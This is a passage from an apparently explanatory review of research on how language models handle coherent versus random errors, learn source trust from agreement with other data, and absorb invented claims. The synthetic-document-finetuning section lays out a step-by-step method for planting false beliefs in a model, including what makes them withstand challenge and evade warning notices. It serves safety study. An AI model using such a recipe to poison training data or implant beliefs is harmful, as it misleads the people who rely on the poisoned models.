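A further experiment, which Krestnikov calls the description-length ladder, varied the length of the false rule instead. The rule stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, so a longer version took more information to describe. At 86 million parameters, as the rule grew from 1 constant to 64, the correct answer's share against the one false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Its share against all the possible false answers went from 55.6% to 51.3%, so longer rules didn't reduce the overall probability of false answers.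 The correct answer gained on the corpus's false answer because the models had learned less of the longer rules.

The first rung of the ladder, with a single constant, is the one exception to the finding that coherent errors do as well as correct answers. The false rule always gave one predictable answer, yet the correct answer received between 55.6% and 63.0% of the probability at all four model sizes. Krestnikov constructed this rule differently from the other coherent errors and leaves open which of its properties made the difference. This result is a reason not to assume that every consistent falsehood splits the probability evenly with the truth.

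The latest version withdraws three claims. The first is that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system becomes longer to describe. The second is that coherent errors can push the correct answer below an even split, an effect that came from the shorter false solutions. The third is that the preference against random errors appears at every model size. In the aggregate share, this preference appears only at 86 million parameters in the paired corpus and only from 12 million upward in the unpaired corpus.

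The coherent rules often corrupted several steps of a solution, while random errors corrupted only one. In one of the original controls, Krestnikov therefore made random errors that affected as many steps as the coherent ones. Pair accuracy was still 74.5% with these random errors, compared with 47.2% with coherent errors. This rules out the number of corrupted steps as the cause of the difference, but not the number of forms the wrong answers could take.

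### A false rule the model can predict

The latest version adds an experiment that gets closer to what consistency does. Its problems are multiplications, and each false answer adds an offset from a fixed table of ten:

false answer = a × b + T[s]

Here T is the table and s, the selector, determines which entry to use. In the simplest version, the selector is the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. For example, 23 × 14 = 322. If the selector is the last digit of the first number, which is 3, and the table gives an offset of 4 for that digit, the false answer is always 326. The false answers are varied, but a model that learns the table can predict each of them.

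Krestnikov also tried selectors that were harder to learn. Two used the sum of two or three last digits. Another added up all the numbers in the problem and chose from the full set of possible false answers. A short program could reproduce this last selector exactly, but none of the models learned it. The test problems were new, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering them. For comparison, the table below also includes random errors and errors from a single rule.

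| Correct answer's aggregate share, % | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer chosen at random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| Chosen by all the numbers (never learned) | 56.1 | 54.8 | not run | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Chosen by one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| One false rule throughout | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |

The correct answer's share was 54% to 57% against random errors, 47.6% to 49.2% against the two selectors of intermediate difficulty, and 43% to 45% against the selector that the model could learn. The selector that no model learned gave nearly the same results as random choice. A pattern in the training data therefore made a difference only if the model could learn it, however briefly a person could write it down.

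The figures for the learnable selector fall below 50%, but this doesn't mean that the models adopted the false system. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the false answer that the table selected, the correct one still held 65.1% of the probability on the two at 474 million parameters. The overall share fell below 50% because the models also put probability on other false answers. They may have shifted toward the false system as a whole, or they may just have been less sure of the correct answer. The saved results can't separate these explanations because they contain ratios, not the underlying probabilities, and the models no longer exist. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems, so one may have taught multiplication better than the other.

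The figures for one false rule aren't fully comparable with the rest either, because they compare the correct answer with a single alternative, while the other rows compare it with the same family of about 17. The fair comparison is between random choice and the one-digit selector, which differ by 10 to 13 points at every size.

A smaller test separates two meanings of consistency, a predictable rule and a set of claims that could all be true. Krestnikov trained 3.5-million-parameter models on contradictory false rules, under which addition gave a result one too high and subtraction a result two too low. For example, 5 + 3 is 9 and 9 − 3 is 4, so adding 3 to 5 and then subtracting it gives 4. Each rule still made its wrong answers predictable. The models preferred the correct answer in 49% of pairs, about as often as with compatible rules, so in this setting contradictions between the false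 rules did little to make the models favor the truth.

In a further test, Krestnikov added steps that made solutions with coherent errors depend on checks in other areas of mathematics. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. This might mean that a false rule does worse when it has consequences elsewhere. But Krestnikov didn't measure the aggregate share for this condition, and the previous results show that pair accuracy alone can be badly misleading.

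### When the false answers are in the majority

Krestnikov also varied frequency, and the two kinds of error produced very different results. When 60% of the solutions contained coherent errors, models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% when 70% of the solutions were false, and to 90% when 80% were. These figures count pairs rather than measure the probability assigned to each answer, so a model that matched frequencies exactly would prefer the majority answer in every pair, even with a majority of 60%. The figures therefore show how reliably a small model followed the more common rule. Vote-splitting doesn't affect them, because each problem in the coherent condition had only one false answer.

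For random errors, a separate experiment gave 86-million-parameter models one correct solution and one, two or four wrong ones for each problem.

| Random errors per correct solution | Frequency matching, % | Measured share, % | Measured share, equal lengths only, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 31.4 |

With four errors for each correct solution, the errors together received nearly two thirds of the probability. But the correct answer's share was well above its frequency in the training data, and it beat a single wrong answer in 76% of pairs. The gap between its share and its training frequency grew as errors became more common. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference for correct answers didn't shrink, because each figure is based on just two training runs and the growth is smaller among solutions of equal length.

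Correct mathematics stands for the truth in these experiments, but the results can also show what happens to any consistent minority. When coherent errors made up 60% of the data, the correct solutions lost most of the comparisons, even though the remaining 40% followed a perfectly consistent rule. When correct solutions made up only 20% of the data but the errors were scattered, the correct solutions usually won. In these models, a consistent minority did well against an inconsistent majority and badly against a consistent one. In the toy corpus of council flats and allotments, the minority and the majority were both consistent, which is the less favourable case for the minority.

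The advantage over a scattered majority may not extend to very small models. In the paper's first version, Krestnikov claimed that models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the truth even when only 10% of solutions were correct. In a later check, pair accuracy in that condition was 59.9%. Krestnikov has since dropped the claim, because the aggregate share for models of this size was 50.2% even when half of the solutions were correct.

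### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov's original explanation came from the principle of minimum description length. The principle treats learning as a way to make a message shorter. A learner can describe its data by first writing down a model and then listing the details that the model doesn't predict. The best model gives the smallest total:

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D | M) is the length of the data when the model is known. Prediction and compression are closely linked because an answer with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to record. An answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three.

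The rules of correct mathematics are short and apply to every problem. Random errors have no common rule, so a learner must record each one separately, and the description of the errors grows with the number of problems. A coherent false rule can be as short as the true one. Krestnikov therefore predicted that the truth would gain probability against random errors but not against coherent ones. The 86-million-parameter results fit both predictions, except on the first rung of the ladder.

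The principle also implies that the truth's advantage should grow with the number of false rules and with the length of each rule. If two false rules apply at random, the learner needs one extra bit per problem to record which rule applied, and with ten rules it needs about 3.3 bits. Contrary to this prediction, the aggregate share did not rise in either experiment.

Measuring compressibility directly also gave no clear support for the original prediction. Krestnikov used gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, to compress the correct and incorrect solutions from nine conditions. Pair accuracy tended to be higher when the false solutions compressed less well (correlation 0.67). But adding false rules makes text more varied and also splits the false probability, so it can raise both figures. Across the five experiments with different numbers of false rules, the correlation with the aggregate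 share was −0.90. Five points are too few to establish that the relationship reverses, but they don't support the prediction.

The results with the learnable selector are compatible with a weaker version of the compression hypothesis. If a model can work out from the problem which false answer comes next, it doesn't have to store that choice separately, so predictable errors take less information to encode. But the selector based on all the numbers was also simple to write down, and the models treated it as random, so description length in the abstract can't be the whole explanation. What a particular model can learn from a particular amount of training seems to matter more. Krestnikov now presents compression as one interpretation of the results, not as something the experiments measured.

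### Beyond mathematics and small models

To test ordinary text, Krestnikov altered names, dates and numbers in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Random substitution replaced each with another of the same type. Coherent substitution used the same replacements throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The training text mixed original and altered paragraphs equally.

With coherent substitution, models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they again chose the consistent false version about as often as the original. With random substitution, they preferred the original in 70% to 72% of pairs. A result of about 70% is not evidence of a preference for truth, although the first version presented it as the same contrast seen in the mathematics experiments. Random substitution typically changed eight items in a paragraph, which allows so many false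 versions that a model that only matched frequencies would prefer the original nearly every time.

The aggregate share couldn't solve this problem. Krestnikov tried paragraphs with only one name to replace, but even these had about 2,800 possible substitutes. A model trained on unaltered Wikipedia text assigned the right name no more than 5.6% of the combined probability, although the ideal was close to 100%. The measure works only when a researcher can list a manageable number of wrong answers. This isn't possible for most disputed questions about politics, history or morals, because people can express the same view in too many ways to list.

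Scale is another limit. The 59.0% figure comes from problems that the models had seen in training. On new problems, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct answer a share of only 45.5% against random errors, and the share was clearly above 50% only at 418 million parameters and above. The 418-million-parameter models also used a newer design, which may account for part of the effect, since a 413-million-parameter model of the older design had a share of 51.2%. The models of 1 to 3 billion parameters went through less than half of their training texts on average, and in most cases Krestnikov trained only two of them per condition. Longer training might change the results at that scale.

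No other group appears to have replicated these experiments, but two independent results agree with parts of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* found that scattered errors improved the accuracy of a model's top answer much more than they raised the probability of a correct answer, which is the same vote-splitting pattern. In the biographies that Pham and colleagues wrote, two conflicting answers that each took one fixed form ended up with nearly equal probabilities. Neither study tested the more novel finding, that a model gives unpredictable errors less probability than their frequency would suggest. That finding rests on one author's work with invented mathematics problems, in which true and false solutions shared a format and nothing indicated who had written them.

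## How models learn which sources to trust from agreement with other data

Unlike Krestnikov's solutions, ordinary documents usually contain clues to their origin. A newspaper report, a novel and a forum post differ in style, and many web pages name their author or publisher. If one kind of text tends to agree with the rest of the training data, a model could give it more weight, even on topics that no other document covers.

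Agreement with other data depends on what other people wrote, so it differs from internal consistency. An elaborate conspiracy theory can be highly consistent internally but agree with very little other data. "Trust" here means that claims from one source affect a model's later answers more than the same claims from another source would.

### A preference for newspapers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts: birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. In one comparison, five newspaper-style biographies gave one set and five novel-style biographies gave the other, so the two sets were equally frequent. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on these texts, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to two short, plain statements, one from each set. The newspaper version was more probable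 in 63.9% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. The figure was 80.1% for birth dates and 55.0% for employers.

Scientific reports did as well as newspapers, and both beat novels and social media posts. Correctly spelled biographies beat misspelled ones in 59.5% of pairs. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family, and two Chinese models tested in Chinese also showed this preference. Like pair accuracy, these scores don't measure the size of the preference. Vote-splitting can't inflate them, because there is only one answer on each side.

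When the test statements were written like a novel, the model still favored the newspaper version 64.8% of the time, so matching styles don't explain the result either. But the model may favor newspapers because plain prose is easier to learn from, rather than because of a record of agreement. Even without any conflict, it learned faster from newspaper-style and scientific biographies than from the other styles, and ended up more accurate.

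### Newspapers with a track record

To test the effect of agreement alone, Li and colleagues made up two groups of newspaper names and began each biography with "According to" and one of the names. They then split the invented people in two. For the evidence people, extra biographies without a source backed one newspaper or the other. The test people had no such backing. At a support ratio of 9:1, each person had these biographies:

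| Biographies per person | Evidence people | Test people |
|---|---|---|
| From a group A newspaper | 1 | 1 |
| From a group B newspaper, with conflicting facts | 1 | 1 |
| No source, agreeing with group A | 9 | 0 |
| No source, agreeing with group B | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a group A newspaper reports that Tom Reed was born in Leeds, and a group B newspaper reports Lyon. Nine other biographies of him give Leeds and one gives Lyon. For Ann Cole, a test person, the only data are two conflicting reports from the same newspapers. Frequency matching would give each reported birthplace a probability of one half. Any preference between them must come from how well each newspaper's reports about other people agreed with the other biographies.

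When support was equal (5:5), the model had almost no preference between the two groups on the test people. When support was unequal, it favoured the better-supported group on all five kinds of fact, and more strongly as the imbalance grew. This preference developed gradually and levelled off after about ten passes through the data. The model also favoured the better-supported group when every biography cited the same newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. It could therefore associate a track record with a numerical property as well as with a name.

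The model's internal representations of newspapers from the same group moved together when the newspaper's name came at the start of the biography, but not when it came at the end. A model that processes text from left to right has already predicted the facts by the time it reaches a name at the end, so the name can't help with those predictions.

Li and colleagues then applied the same method to writing styles. When newspaper-style and novel-style biographies had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when the novels had nine times as much support, it reversed. If clear writing were the whole explanation, the preference should have survived equal support. These results come from fine-tuning on artificial biographies, so they show that agreement can create or remove such a preference, but not that the original preference for newspapers arose this way in pretraining.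 However, *Believe It or Not* found that apparent credibility had little effect in machine-written documents that all taught the same false fact.

### Reputations that change later learning

Li and colleagues trained on the evidence people and the test people together. An earlier paper, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), separated the evidence and test data into two training steps, which makes it a cleaner test of whether a source's record changes how a model later learns from it. The experiment replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, and linked an alias to a person. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz is Cleopatra, according to the source "qwerty".

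In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition said xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, all of them correct, some tagged reliable and others unreliable. It then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The training loss was nearly identical for both kinds of definition, so the model could reproduce them about equally well but used the ones tagged reliable more when answering questions.

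The authors call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text, although nobody designed it to. The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

The experiment most relevant to minority claims made the tags less reliable. When the tags did not predict accuracy, the model ignored them and relied on whether each definition fitted the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they influenced the model more than the fit did. It absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true definitions from the usually unreliable one. A model can therefore absorb a claim that other training examples contradict if the claim comes from a source that is usually right.

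Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave the model definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen. When asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, and when they trained on everything in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag. The two-stage experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model learns to discount an unreliable source than that it learns to favour a reliable source over an unfamiliar one.

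The training step may explain this. Each definition and each question pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called a gradient. After the first stage, the gradients from new definitions with the reliable tag pointed more nearly the same way as the gradients from the matching questions, so learning such a definition also improved the answers. This fits the results, but the researchers don't claim to know why the gradients line up. The model might instead look up the tag when it answers a question, but that is unlikely for the standard format, because the researchers tried to recover the tag from the model's internal state at that moment and couldn't.

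### Groups of truthful writers

Real text is seldom tagged, and no source is right about everything. Joshi and colleagues propose that a model groups writers who share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, into a "persona". If writers who are reliable on medicine resemble writers who are reliable on history, the model can learn a single truthful persona that covers both subjects. This idea underlies their work with arithmetic agents, whose truthfulness carried over to a new operator only when other agents had been truthful throughout.

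The researchers' main test on a real language model used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. When the researchers rated the answers themselves, the figures were lower but followed the same pattern. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions wasn't the cause. Training on a fifth of the data worked as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly selected a way of answering that the model already had.

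Some of the gain may be specific to this set of questions, because many of them contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers cut it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads across subjects is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

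The arithmetic models also seem to work out both the true and the false answer, then output the one that suits the agent named in the equation. Just before a model answered, simple classifiers could recover the true answer from its internal state at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent the equation named. A classifier for the result of an unrelated operation did much worse.

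In this account, a model doesn't need labels marking which persona is right. People who share the same set of misconceptions also form a recognisable group, and a model can learn to continue their writing just as well. Agreement among truthful writers lets a model learn truth as a category, but doesn't by itself make the model write truthfully by default.

### How a model comes to track truth

Joshi and colleagues gave each agent a name that the model could read. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to separate true from false without such a cue.

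Researchers already knew that many models separate true from false statements internally. A model represents each point in a text as a long list of numbers, and a truth direction is a way of weighting those numbers so that true statements score higher than false ones. Models learn this direction during pretraining. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), simple classifiers separated true from false statements perfectly using the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, but did little better than chance when the network's parameters were random. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that post-training largely preserves the direction.

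Ravfogel and colleagues propose that the direction arises because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. They trained a very small model on pairs of facts, such as the capital of France followed by the nationality of Churchill. In a fraction ρ of the pairs both facts were true, and in the rest both answers were random. A model that can tell whether the first fact is true knows whether to expect a true answer to the second. With many possible answers, this knowledge saves

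H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per pair. If half of the pairs are true, the saving is one bit. If 99% are true, it is only 0.08 bits, which is still enough for training to act on.

At 99%, the model learned in two steps. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and for some time it predicted the right second answer even after a false first one. After about 7,500 batches, a truth direction appeared quite suddenly, and at about the same time the model became less confident in the memorised answer when the first statement was false. The model detects falsehood by comparing the answer in the text with the one it has memorised. Parts of its internal state cancel out when the two match, so a mismatch leaves a larger remainder, which a later rescaling step turns into lower confidence.

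So the standard for truth is what the model has memorized. In this experiment, the "true" answer is by definition the one that most often follows the subject in training. If most of a corpus repeated the same misconception, the model would presumably represent the misconception as true and the correction as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly warns that classifiers of this kind may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

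Some of the predictions hold in a full-sized model. Llama-3-8B assigned the right answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its internal state along the truth direction tended to restore the right answer. There is less evidence that falsehoods cluster in natural text. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But those labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false. The figure therefore shows that denials cluster, which doesn't establish that false claims do.

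### When repetition beats the better source

If models learn to weigh sources by their agreement with other data, they should resist a poor source that just repeats itself. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested something close to this, but with conflicting text in the prompt instead of in training. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one detail about an invented person, place or organisation, and asked for that detail. They measured how much the answer probabilities changed when each table had a named source.

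The models favoured government sources over newspapers, and 11 of the 13 favoured both over individuals and social media users. All the sources were fictional, so these preferences must come from the type of source rather than any particular source's record. This is roughly what we would expect if models learn trust from agreement and government and newspaper text was reliable in training, though other explanations would fit too.

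When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models switched from favoring the government's table to favoring the user's. The probabilities shifted by 30 percentage points on average. The shift was only slightly larger, at 34 points, when two different users gave the same table. When the two users' names appeared together above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government's table. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, and very little to the number of people who agreed.

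Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning one small model to answer the same way with and without repetition worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this fine-tuning cut the effect of repetition by nearly 80%.

These results can't be applied directly to training. A model can compare two tables in a prompt, but during training, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, it often doesn't see several documents on one subject together. It therefore has to check each new document against what it has already stored, which isn't neatly attributed to sources. Li and colleagues also varied the wording of their supporting biographies, so their experiment doesn't show whether nine copies of one text would have made the model trust a newspaper as much.

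### Frequency at one remove

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to trust a newspaper that agreed with nine out of ten biographies. A statement counts as true in Ravfogel and colleagues' model if it matches the most common answer. Both raise the question of whether trust in a source is just frequency measured on other facts.

Statistical methods for combining conflicting reports also infer reliability from agreement, but as *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) explains, the classic versions assume that the sources are independent. Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If they reach the same answer independently, it is about 93% likely to be right, but if two of them copied the third, it is still only 70% likely. Ordinary training has no step that checks for copying. Every copy adds to the loss, so a widely copied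 error can increase the model's trust in the sources that repeat it and reduce its trust in those that don't.

Even so, frequency alone does not explain two results. First, a source's track record affects whether a model accepts its claims even when a claim appears only as often as the competing claim, or less often, as with Ann Cole's birthplace and the false definitions from a usually reliable tag. A model could therefore accept a minority claim more readily than its frequency would suggest if the source agrees with the majority on most things. This would not help a group that disagrees with the majority on everything.

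Second, other data can agree with a source without repeating its claims. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, no other document stated that xyz was Cleopatra. The answers only described someone who had been a queen, and the definition was useful because it helped predict them. This is closer to connectedness than to frequency, since a source gains trust when the consequences of its claims appear in other data.

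Text can also be useful for prediction simply because it repeats. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, mixed useful facts, which recurred in training, with seven times as much junk text. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge that a model stored by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two, although nothing in the training data explained the marker. The marked text had this advantage because its facts recurred, not because they prevailed over conflicting text.

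Signs of origin seem to help models trained on real web text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with each page's address in front of the text needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training. But an address could help by marking pages that are reliable, repetitive or similar to each other. Gao and colleagues found that random strings worked as well as web domains, which is consistent with any of these explanations. An experiment that separates agreement from frequency would have to compare a source whose claims many documents copy with a source that has support from fewer documents but better predicts other facts. None of these studies made that comparison.

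## What makes a belief taught through documents take hold

Training can make a model repeat a claim without making it use the claim for anything else. Safety researchers often want to see how a model behaves when it treats an invented claim as true. They usually use synthetic document finetuning, which means fine-tuning the model on many machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. Because they control every document, they can separately vary how much the documents agree, how varied they are and how many there are.

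### Writing a world in which the claim is true

One of the false claims in *Believe It or Not* is that cakes should bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). The researchers taught it to a model in five steps:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then thought of specific documents of each type and wrote them. They averaged about 500 tokens.
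3. A language model criticised and revised each document.
4. The researchers put the same tag at the start of every document and added an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the trained model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
5. They fine-tuned a finished chat model, usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 web pages.

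The description also covers details that a single false sentence would leave open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a year on Earth might have a different length, and the description can specify whether it does.

The researchers taught 24 false claims in this way, one at a time, and sorted them by plausibility. The least plausible, which they call egregious, contradict basic knowledge, as the claim about gravity does. Subtle claims are technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest are false accounts of events from before or after the model's training cutoff. For comparison, the researchers also tried stating each claim in the prompt and editing the parts of the network that store a fact.

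### Three tests of belief depth

Belief depth is the degree to which a taught claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. *Believe It or Not* measures it by how the model uses the claim in related tasks, how well the claim withstands challenge, and how the model represents the claim internally.

To test whether models would apply a claim, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget depends on baking temperature only indirectly, because hotter ovens may wear out sooner. A second model judged whether each answer fitted 450°F or 350°F better, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Models that had learned a claim from documents or had it in their prompt usually applied it, but models with edited networks mostly didn't.

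Models trained on documents usually kept a false claim when challenged, unless it was egregious, while models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up. The researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Longer reasoning didn't do much to correct the models either. One model noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. Models changed sides partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

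For the internal test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell ordinary true statements from false ones using the model's internal state. The classifier labelled most of the taught claims true and the facts they replaced false. But it did the same for claims stated in the prompt, which models readily abandoned, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

In a stricter version, researchers taught one smaller model 20 false and 20 true claims and trained classifiers on examples of both. The classifiers detected most of the false claims but missed all the events dated after the model's training data and three of the five dated before. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the classifiers picked up on this.

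### Agreement and plain statement

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers tested which features of the documents mattered. They began with documents that sometimes contradicted the description of the invented world, stated the claim vaguely, and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a language model revise the documents with a different aim each time. Belief rose substantially when the revision made the documents agree with the description or state the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. The paper shows these effects only in a graph, which makes their order clear but not their exact size.

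This result supports the idea that consistency matters, but it doesn't separate consistency from frequency as cleanly as Krestnikov's arithmetic does. If a document gives 450°F in one paragraph and 350°F in another, changing the second to 450°F makes the document consistent but also repeats the false claim. Some of the gain may therefore come from repetition.

The model's belief was about the same whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. These documents all supported the same claim, unlike the conflicting newspapers in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the model had no conflict to resolve by distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones.

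Even explicit warnings did little to prevent belief. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. According to a graph, both notices reduced belief only in egregious claims, although the models could identify the documents as false when asked.

One kind of warning did prevent belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted them. Context alone doesn't explain why this worked when a notice at the top of a document didn't, since either could have tied the false facts to one context, as the Alder Group's name did in the toy corpus. The researchers suggest that pretending lets the model learn the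 false answers as part of a role, which leaves its ordinary answers unchanged.

### Variety, number and reuse

To test variety, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. With the least variety, the documents were all paraphrases of the description. More variety made almost no difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but greatly improved its use of the claim in related tasks and estimates. These results also appear only as a graph.

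This experiment comes close to testing connectedness with frequency held fixed. Paraphrases of the cake description teach the model what to say about baking temperatures. Documents about oven repairs, kitchen burns and cooking classes would also give it practice at predicting text in which the temperature has consequences. But using more prompts probably adds new types of document as well as new subjects, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. Document type seems to have some effect, since synthetic documents worked better than plain explanatory text with the same total number of tokens.

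Variety may also help because some documents happen to resemble the later task. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that models could often state a taught fact when asked about it but didn't use it in their work. In some experiments, recall improved greatly when the documents' content was closer to the task. For example, they suggest that a document saying European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites TypeScript code, so one could instead use documents about European rules for rewriting TypeScript services. They also found that large synthetic collections can be less varied than they look, since theirs contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times.

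The number of documents mattered most for implausible claims. *Believe It or Not* compared 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, models gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle claims and events before the cutoff. Adding more documents continued to strengthen belief in egregious claims, as well as belief measured by a harder test, in which the model read full descriptions of the true and false worlds and chose the likelier one.

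A larger collection also means more training, so the researchers separately tested repeating a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps. This barely affected belief in the more plausible claims but weakened belief in egregious ones. The appendix gives few exact figures, but for one egregious claim, the rate of belief on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

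Højmark and Scheurer got somewhat different results with repetition. They trained on about 20.5 million tokens, roughly the same amount as in *Believe It or Not*, but in a single pass over about 9,600 longer documents. In several experiments, three passes through a third as much text produced the best recall and the largest changes in behaviour. They used different models and tasks and give no figures for this comparison, but their experience suggests that some repetition can be worth the loss of variety.

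### Variety across facts

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* varied both the number of facts and the number of documents about each. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many false facts, and put each document's fact in a special tag before the text. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model about it. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

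On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. There were 100 documents per fact throughout, so the larger collections also involved more training. In a separate test with only 40 facts, adding documents helped much less:

| Documents per fact | Belief rate on new facts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
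| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

Training on 10,000 documents about 100 facts produced about twice the belief rate of training on 20,000 documents about 40 facts. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different new facts, but it suggests that the number of facts mattered more than the number of documents about each.

Here the models carry over a habit of treating the tag's contents as true, which isn't the same as believing a particular claim. Some models had learned only to follow the tag. A 27-billion-parameter model acted on about 90% of the new facts, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt was no more than 20%. The trained 8-billion-parameter model gave stronger signs of belief. When researchers translated its internal states into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" were about as rare for tagged falsehoods as for true facts, though this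 comparison appears only as a graph. Egregious facts remained hard to teach with this method too.

### When a claim contradicts what the model knows

The gravity claim shows that a model can use a taught belief in some contexts and reject it in others. After training, the model used the inverse cube law in physics problems, and the claim affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to find the errors in a text about the law, it identified the law as false.

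The training documents all described the same world, so disagreement among them doesn't explain this brittleness. The claim conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining. *Believe It or Not* found that the probability the original model gave to a false answer was a good predictor of how well the claim would take hold. Across the 24 claims, this probability explained about 60% of the variation on most tests. The model's rating of each claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

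A likely reason is that pretraining teaches many facts that depend on the correct law of gravity, such as how planets and satellites move. Documents about a different law may change the model's answer to a physics problem but leave much of this knowledge intact. When someone asks the model to look for errors, it can use that knowledge to reject the claim. By contrast, very little else the model knows depends on one of the plausible claims, that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.

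The experiments don't test this explanation directly, and frequency could account for part of the difference. Pretraining text probably states the law of gravity far more often than it reports Johnson's decision. A clean test would compare well-known but isolated facts with obscure facts that have many consequences. The hockey puck fact in Churina and colleagues' experiments is close to the first kind, and enough repetition did overturn such facts in small models. But the researchers didn't put the new answers through challenges like these.

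The high scores for events after the model's training cutoff also call for some caution. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false versions said these events hadn't happened. The original model often already found the false versions more plausible.

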